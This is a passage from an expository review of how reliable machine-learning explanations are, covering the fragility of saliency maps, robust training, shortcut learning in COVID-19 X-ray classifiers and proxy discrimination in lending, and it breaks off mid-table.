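At the point $(1,0)$, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the explanation gives $x_2$ no importance. If $x_2$ moves to 0.02, the score rises only to 1.02 and the application still succeeds, but the gradient becomes $(1,2)$, which makes $x_2$ twice as important as $x_1$.

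The cause is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the model's second derivatives. Here its only nonzero entry is 100, for $x_2$, so the gradient changes by $100\times0.02=2$. The score changes by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.02^2=0.02$. The explanation changes in proportion to the step and the score in proportion to its square, which for a small step is far smaller.

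Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that each saliency map accurately shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. Explanations that compare the input with a baseline can be more stable. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1,0)$ before the change and $(1,0.02)$ after it.

### The first attacks on saliency maps

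Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to show this fragility systematically, using 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They searched for changes that would alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same and changing no pixel by more than a set amount. To measure the effect, they counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new maps.

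Even random noise at the highest setting reduced the average overlap to less than 30%, although it did not change the overall shape of the maps much. Deliberate changes disrupted the maps far more. In one case, the most important region of a photograph of a trailer truck moved from the truck to a cloud above it, while the model still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, but its maps still changed.

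Across 1,000 small images, the input change that most disturbed a network's explanation tended to be at right angles to the change that most disturbed its prediction. Testing a network for one kind of fragility may therefore reveal little about the other.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new explanation would look like. They took an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, and searched for an altered image $x'$ that made the following sum small:

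$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. They used this method to give a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat, and to make another explanation map spell out "this explanation was manipulated".

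They repeated the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. By three measures of similarity, the new maps closely matched their targets and the altered images closely matched the originals. No label changed, and the output typically changed by around 0.001. They also proved that a gradient explanation, scaled to a fixed length, can change by at most the network's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance between the two images, measured along the surface on which the output stays constant.

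Since curvature sets the limit, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network. This largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. But the smoothed copy did not make the decision, so its more stable explanations could be less faithful to the network that did.

### A test on text classifiers

These attacks required someone to search for a harmful change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested the effect of ordinary noise such as typos, missing words and rephrasing. They compared six models on classifying short film reviews, long film reviews and news articles. For each of these three tasks, they altered 200 texts in 18 ways each, using six kinds of change at three levels of severity, which gave 64,800 cases across the six models.

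The explanation method deleted each word in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The word whose deletion caused the largest fall was the top reason. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top reason changed after the text was altered.

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, small models that read a text and assign it a label. The other four are decoders, large language models that generate text. The last column follows from the label consistency that Zhang and colleagues report.

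| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, label unchanged | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% | 3.9% |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

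On average, the decoders' flip rate was 73% lower than the encoders'. Among the decoders, the largest models' rate was 44% lower than the smallest models'. Removing words changed the encoders' top word 83% of the time and the decoders' 20%, though some of these flips are unavoidable because the removed word is sometimes the top word. Synonyms and rephrasing changed the top word in only 2% to 3% of cases for both groups.

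The encoders had much less stable explanations than the decoders but more stable decisions. Someone who judged the models' robustness by how stable their explanations were would have ranked them in the wrong order.

The encoder figures call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate any of the models were or how they trained the encoders for these tasks. RoBERTa never changed its label in 10,800 cases, even with a fifth of the words missing, but a classifier that gave every text the same label would get the same result. The comparison between encoders and decoders also can't separate the effect of model type from that of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the smallest decoder is more than 50 times larger than either encoder. The trend among the decoders is more convincing, although it is based on four models.

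Zhang and colleagues work at the software company Workday, which screens personnel and financial compliance cases. Auditors objected to the encoders' explanations because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag. Zhang and colleagues recommend the largest decoders for regulated uses, although these cost 636 times as much as BERT. They warn that even a model with a low flip rate can be "stably misleading", because the flip rate does not measure faithfulness.

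### Why a stable explanation need not be faithful

Explanations can agree with one another (stability) without matching the model (faithfulness). In the example with $x_2$, the model's slope differs between the two points, so an explanation that reported the same slope at both would be perfectly stable but wrong for at least one of them.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared explanation methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, and found a conflict between stability and faithfulness. SmoothGrad ranked second for stability and last for faithfulness. Integrated Gradients was among the less stable methods but scored higher for faithfulness.

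They measured faithfulness by replacing groups of pixels with neutral values and checking whether the output changed most for the groups with the highest attributions. This test may put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because it suits methods whose attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, and SmoothGrad reports average slopes. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a method for its stability alone.

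Some maps are stable because they hardly depend on the model. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reviews earlier checks in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, or trained it on random labels. Several popular methods still produced much the same map. Such a map may follow the object's outline, but it can't show what the network learned. The plain gradient passed these checks, although its maps look noisier.

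Low stability is also hard to interpret, because the usual scores mix up weaknesses of the explanation method with weaknesses of the model. If a small input change flips the model's decision, a change in the explanation is not evidence against the explanation method. Kiourti and colleagues added faint noise to one image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With slightly more noise, it misclassified 85%.

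To separate the stability of an explanation method from that of the network it explains, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network for each task. On chest X-rays, a standard measure ranked the method Guided Backpropagation third for stability on the network with 94.5% accuracy and last on the one with 76.5%. They then compared explanations only between similar images to which the network gave similar scores. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

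### Explanations of robust models

If the model's curvature makes its explanations fragile, a better model may fix the problem. It seems reasonable to expect more trustworthy explanations from a robust model that has been properly checked. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, in which developers find the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then train the network on the altered images.

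Shah and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, then trained one new network on images showing only the top-ranked pixels and another on images showing only the bottom-ranked ones. If the gradient picks out the pixels that matter, the first network should be more accurate.

With ordinary networks, when the images showed less than 40% of their pixels, the new networks learned more from the bottom-ranked pixels than from the top-ranked ones on two of the four datasets. With adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels were more useful on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training widened the gap.

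This test shows which pixels are useful to a new network, which may not be the pixels the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a meaningless pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

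When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. The researchers infer that an ordinary network stays sensitive to every place where a digit might appear in other images, and they proved that this can happen in a simplified version of the task. A viewer who saw the pattern highlighted would wrongly conclude that the network had used it. With adversarial training, the gradient comes closer to showing what people assume it shows.

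Robust training makes a model's gradients show shapes that people recognise, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a reason in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Some small changes turn an image into another realistic image, and others only add something like static. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small changes, a model is relatively insensitive to static exactly when its gradient points mostly towards realistic changes. In practice, robust training makes gradients point this way. More robustness is not always better. The paper distinguishes weak and excessive robustness from a middle range in which the model behaves much like an ideal classifier.

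### Why cleaner maps may not be more faithful

Adversarial training also makes saliency maps sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. The linear model with 1,000 inputs helps to show why. If each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift in the score is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

which for that model is $0.05\times10=0.5$. Adversarial training in effect penalizes this sum, and statisticians have long used the same penalty to push many weights to exactly zero.

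*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for two-layer networks, using a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments on larger networks, the maps became sparser when the training limited the change to each pixel separately, but not when it limited the total size of the change across all pixels. How clean a map looks therefore depends partly on which attack the developers trained the network to resist. A sparse gradient still accurately describes the network's slopes, but its sparsity is not separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

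Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a deeper objection. A classifier usually computes a score $f_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels out:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}}$$

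But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose the score for "approve" is $x_1+50x_2^2$ and the score for "refuse" is $50x_2^2$. The difference between them is $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on any decision. The gradient of the "approve" score at $(1,\,0.02)$ is still $(1,2)$, which makes $x_2$ look twice as important as $x_1$.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look meaningful because a network's scores also contain a rough model of what each class looks like. When they trained networks to improve this model, the gradients became more structured. They conjecture that adversarial training may do something similar. If so, a clean gradient map of a dog could show what dogs look like in general instead of the features the network used to distinguish this dog from a wolf.

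The objection applies most directly to maps based on the score of a single class. It doesn't account for the findings of Shah and colleagues, who got similar results with the gradient of the network's error, which stays the same when $g$ is added. But many saliency maps use a single score, and the viewer usually has no way to know.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both faithfulness and people's trust. They tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels and seeing how quickly accuracy fell, with higher scores for more faithful maps:

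| Images | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, adversarial training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training improved three of the six scores, left one unchanged and slightly lowered two. The maps were also more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. All six results got worse on another measure of stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output. This may be partly because the outputs of robust networks change less, so any given change in the explanation is larger by comparison.

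Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps for clothing and small photographs to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from the ordinary networks and 3.08 with maps from the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had made the maps much more plausible, but their faithfulness had barely changed for these two kinds of image. The adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better, but the students were rating their trust in the classification of unaltered images, on which these networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

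### Outside image recognition

There is less evidence from other kinds of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that the features a robust model learns match human perception in images but not necessarily elsewhere, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful where they don't match. This matters for credit scoring, where the data are tables of incomes and debts and the highlighted parts don't form a shape that people can check by eye.

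*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with an adversarially trained one on two tasks, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. To cover 90% of the total attribution on the first task, the ordinary model needed 343 features and the adversarially trained model needed 276. On the second task, they needed 90 and 63. An auditor would have fewer features to inspect in the adversarially trained model, but those features would not necessarily give a more faithful explanation of it.

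The evidence that robust models have more trustworthy explanations is therefore good for the gradients of image classifiers, but much weaker for other methods and data. The degree of robustness also matters. After adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network of Bhusal and colleagues withstood attacks on 54.3% of images, up from 4.8%, but still failed on nearly half.

Stability under small input changes is only one thing to check. A lender's model that marks down every applicant from a certain postcode may give the same answer when the other figures change slightly, and its explanations may be equally stable. Passing such a test also does not show that a medical model will work in a new hospital.

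## Models that rely on shortcuts in the training data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the patient's body. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

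### How the data invited shortcuts

Because COVID-19 was new, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and developers combined images from different places. DeGrave and colleagues did the same for their first dataset. Its 408 COVID-positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web material. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

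Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore revealed an image's label. The side markers differed in style, and only the positive collection contained arrows and similar annotations. A network could score well by recognising which collection an image came from, without learning anything about lungs.

The 2018 study *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* gives an idea of how much an image's source can contribute to a model's accuracy. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. A trivial model that used only the rate of pneumonia in each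 patient's hospital system had an AUC of 0.861 on the images from the original two.

Some algebra shows where that figure comes from. Suppose that a share $a$ of the sick patients and a share $b$ of the healthy ones come from the hospital system with more pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital system alone then gives

$$\text{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\bigl[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

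The first term counts the pairs ranked correctly, and the square bracket counts the ties, which are worth half. An AUC of 0.861 means $a-b$ is about 0.72. In the COVID-19 data, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from the other, so $a=1$ and $b=0$, and a network that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1.

### Performance at new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half of the predictive performance they had shown on new images from the original sources.

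Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on images from elsewhere, although the data had seemed better for training because the positive and negative images came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods, so they still differed in ways a network could use as shortcuts.

A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network uses shortcuts, because the task itself may have changed. Published figures probably show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

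These networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that doctors likely used them rarely or not at all, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But developers had assembled data in the same way for CT scans and for other diseases.

### What the saliency maps showed and what they left open

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the outline of the heart, and one infected patient's map highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely check these areas for signs of COVID-19.

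A bright marker on a map suggests, but doesn't prove, that the marker affected the diagnosis. Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. The researchers tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

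The maps also often highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the predicted odds of a positive result about 700-fold. These figures describe individual images, so they show that a marker or a posture can dominate the model's decision, but not how often it does.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. The generated images had lung changes that a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain real signs of disease. The images also had new or missing side markers and different brightness at the borders. When the researchers ran the original classifiers on these images, the predictions usually changed. This confirms that the changes mattered as a group, but only the swaps by hand could isolate the effect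 of a marker.

Without these extra tests, even a map that highlighted the lungs would have been hard to interpret, because it would not show what the network found there. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that their heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists considered important, but they still found signs of bias in their data.

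Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in images from other hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the original and the new hospital, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance at both. The difference in how patients were positioned also held in both the American and Spanish data. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts too, which testing a model at another hospital can miss.

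DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to apply explanation methods before a model reaches the clinic. But the conditions of their audit were unusually favourable to such methods, because they knew how the data had been put together, suspected shortcuts from the start and had seen performance fall. They also looked at many images, and Janizek warned in the Allen School's account that a model may seem to behave well on "a handful of x-rays".

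### A controlled test with planted shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks, so the number that the maps missed is unknown. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves.

Researchers trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, they added an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray task, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty, so a network could learn to predict "pre-puberty" whenever it detected the tag.

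To check whether a network had learned this, Adebayo and colleagues calculated a spurious score. They took images that had no signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class $j$. They then added the signal $c$ and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{score}=\Pr\bigl[f(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$. A network with a score above 0.85 for one of the signals counted as a shortcut model. A network counted as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

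With both kinds of model available, the researchers could compare their saliency maps. They used a standard measure of how alike two images look, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known signal.** For an image with the signal, how similar is the shortcut model's map to an ideal map that highlights only the signal? A high score means that the method can confirm a shortcut that the user already suspects.
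- **Cause for concern.** For an image without the signal, how similar is the shortcut model's map to the clean model's? This represents an engineer who has never heard of the tag and looks only at ordinary images. A high score means that the shortcut model looks normal.
- **False alarm.** For an image with the signal, how similar is the clean model's map to the shortcut model's? A high score means that the clean model may seem to use the signal too. A variant compares the clean model's map with the ideal map.

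The hand X-rays gave these results, each an average over several trained networks:

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Cause for concern: tag | False alarm: tag | False alarm against ideal map: tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
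| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

When the user knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, all four methods highlighted it reasonably well. They did not highlight the blurred background as well, even though the networks relied on it as strongly as on the tag and the researchers knew exactly where it was.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not alert a user to a tag that the user doesn't know about. Their figures support this best for Guided Backpropagation, where the maps of the clean model and the shortcut model were very similar (0.75). For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps did differ visibly. An engineer who has only one model can't see this difference, because there is no clean model to compare it with. The difference may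 also have little to do with the shortcut, since networks trained from different random seeds can have quite different maps. The published table doesn't include a comparison between two clean models.

The opposite error was also common. The clean models' maps often highlighted the tag, even though those models hardly ever changed their answer when it appeared. With the dog photographs, the clean model's plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the shortcut model's were (0.71). Seeing the tag highlighted therefore gave users no good reason to think that the model relied on it.

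One possible cause is that an ordinary network's gradient can highlight parts of the image that don't affect the answer, as Shah and colleagues found. Guided Backpropagation has the added weakness that its maps depend little on what the network's later layers have learned. This may be why it was best at finding the known tag and also had the highest false alarm scores.

A hospital that buys a model because its maps don't highlight a tag may find that the model fails when the tag changes. If the hospital rejects every model whose maps do highlight a tag, it may turn down a sound one, or the developer may spend months removing a dependence that doesn't exist.

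The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did poorly on blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the clean and shortcut models. A program called ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

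The other method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. If the user starts with a tagged image, the top-ranked images tend to have tags too, which reveals the shortcut. But the user has to think to try a tagged image. Researchers often judge these rankings by how many of the top images belong to the right class. This figure rose when the model used a shortcut, and a user could easily take that as a sign of a better model.

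### The study of 200 participants

To see whether people could use the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants looked at dog breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Some participants saw explanations, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

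| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut models. This matches the results from the map comparisons, because TCAV lets the user ask about a specific suspicion.

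The explanations were still of some use. Participants who had no warning rated the shortcut models a point lower with any of the three explanations than with predictions alone, and these differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the shortcut models a point below the clean ones. A rating of 3 suggests doubt, which might lead to further checks in a hospital but would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model.

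The study is limited as evidence about medicine because the participants were judging dogs, and about half had little or no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist might notice a highlighted hospital tag more readily, but separate experiments examine how clinicians respond to explanations.

### Shortcuts that a program can detect

Saliency maps might contain signs of a shortcut even when people can't see them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by training a second network to classify whether an explanation came from a model that relies on a shortcut or from a clean one.

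They also had a technical objection to the earlier measures. In a toy example, they replaced the heat maps with pure noise and calculated the known signal measure in their own setup. The noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for perfect explanations. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scores evidently depend a good deal on how researchers prepare the maps.

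The detector's accuracy is easier to interpret. If it can do no better than 50%, it has found nothing in the explanations that separates the two kinds of model. In theory, its training loss $\ell$ gives an even more exact measure:

$$\ell\approx1-D_{JS}$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. This holds only for a nearly perfect detector, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

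They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of simple shapes. The detector's accuracy, from the lowest to the highest of the three signals, was:

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With the three-dimensional shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even for heat maps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut in these maps. So part of the failure that Adebayo and colleagues measured may come from how people read explanations rather than from missing information.

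But a hospital could not use this method to check a model it has bought. For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones, then used 70 of each to train the detector and the rest to test it. The test used new models but the same signal, so someone has to know or guess the shortcut before training the detector. The experiments also don't show that a detector trained on stripes would detect a hospital tag, or that the result holds for real X-rays, which vary far more than simple shapes.

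### Recent methods for medical models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find shortcuts in medical models without having a person inspect maps one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that shortcuts remain a problem because the images developers set aside for testing often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. It adds that audits using explanations have repeatedly found unexpected faults in accurate models. One method it describes, SpRAy, clusters the maps of many images so that a group of decisions made for an odd reason may stand out.

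*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses a similar idea to look for unusual explanations or unusual patterns inside the network, then marks the affected images and uses them to correct the model. The paper applies this partly automatic procedure to skin cancer, disorders of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and heart disease in electrocardiograms. It is the best reason to be less pessimistic than Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody has to name the shortcut at the start. But a person with medical knowledge still has to decide whether an unusual pattern is a shortcut or a rare sign of disease, and a search for outliers may miss a shortcut that affects most of the images.

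Shortcuts that people can't see are harder to find. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same researchers compared the attribution maps of a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with those of networks that predicted sex or race. The overlap indicated that the disease classifier was using these traits. Such comparisons can detect shortcuts that people can't see, but the researchers had to decide in advance to test for sex and race.

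Another approach is to change the images and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a generative model that modifies chest X-rays for this purpose, and criticizes saliency maps because experts must review large numbers of them by hand. This approach extends what DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved markers and shoulders. It measures the effect on the output directly, but the tester must still decide what to alter.

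The data can also be checked for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-positive images from the negative ones, that shortcut is present in the data. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

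DeGrave and Janizek considered better data more important than the design of the network. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This brings $a$ and $b$ closer together in the formula for AUC. If they are equal, knowing which hospital an image came from predicts whether it is positive no better than guessing.

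Researchers still know little about how networks carry out these shortcuts internally. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies chest X-ray models, describes the reliance on shortcuts as established but its mechanism as unknown. Researchers also have no agreed way to prove an explanation wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) gives this as one reason individual researchers in medical imaging cannot confidently provide good explanations.

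### Accurate models with faithful explanations

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions at every hospital and a perfectly faithful explanation still do not show that a model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Accuracy tests compare the model's answers with the true outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither examines how the disease produces the signs in the image.

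The COVID-19 networks are the simplest case. The maps correctly showed that the networks relied on both side markers and cloudy areas in the lungs, but they did not show which feature was medically relevant. The researchers could tell only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

A shortcut is harder to detect when it works at every hospital where anyone can test the model. Suppose that sick patients always lie in one position for the X-ray and healthy patients in another. A model that recognises the position will give the same answers as one that recognises the disease, so more test data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Testers would have to edit an image to show a sick patient in the healthy patients' position, or find a ward where every patient lies the same way. Both require knowledge from outside the model and its explanation.

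Oh and Jin then imagine a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. Even this model might reach its answers by a process unlike the one in the real world, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. One reply is that developers could build known causes into the model, so that its structure has to match the real process. Oh and Jin answer that the explanation would then only repeat what the developers already knew.

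The argument is aimed at scientists who use explanations to learn about nature, and how well it applies to medicine depends on the case. A model that is right about every possible patient is a good diagnostic tool however it works, and Oh and Jin accept that accurate tracking can justify belief in a prediction. But no hospital can test a model on every possible patient. The patient-position example is more worrying because the model would pass every available test and then fail when a hospital changed how it takes X-rays.

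### When explanations help to find a shortcut

Explanations are most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut. For example, a radiologist who suspects that an arthritis model relies on a hospital tag should follow the advice of Adebayo and colleagues by choosing images that contain the tag and asking for the explanation of the grade that the tag predicts. An explanation map for an untagged knee, or for a different grade, may show nothing unusual.

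If the map highlights the tag, it could still be a false alarm. The next step is to add the tag to other images, or remove it, and compare the effect on the diagnosis with the effect of changing random patches. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the role of the side markers this way. Adebayo and colleagues calculated the spurious score in essentially the same way, without using an explanation. When a suspicion is easy to test by editing images, the direct test is better evidence than the map.

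Maps can sometimes lead people to suspect a shortcut they hadn't considered. DeGrave and colleagues tested the position of the shoulders because their maps kept highlighting it, and many of the students in the husky experiment mentioned snow only after seeing LIME's explanations. In both cases, the shortcut was visible and confined to one part of the image, and anyone who knew the subject could tell it was irrelevant. But a blurred background, the patient's sex or the type of scanner can affect the whole image, so maps that highlight only the lungs are not good evidence that a model ignores these factors.

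## Models that discriminate

When a lender discriminates through a proxy for race or sex, its model never uses race or sex themselves, so an explanation of a refusal correctly gives them no weight even though the lender is unfair.

### A lender that decides by postcode

Suppose a town has two postcodes and two groups of equal size, A and B. Postcode 1 is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A lender approves everyone in postcode 1 and refuses everyone in postcode 2. Its approval rates are therefore 80% for group A, 20% for group B and 50% overall.

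A member of group B who lives in postcode 2 is refused and asks for an explanation. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the model's output for her is 0 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP's shares must add up to the difference, −0.5.

How SHAP divides this total depends on how it fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. The usual software varies them independently of the known ones. Another version respects the correlations between inputs, and this is the version that Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give as the definition of SHAP. The expected outputs are:

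| Known inputs | Inputs varied independently | Correlations respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Postcode 2 | 0 | 0 |
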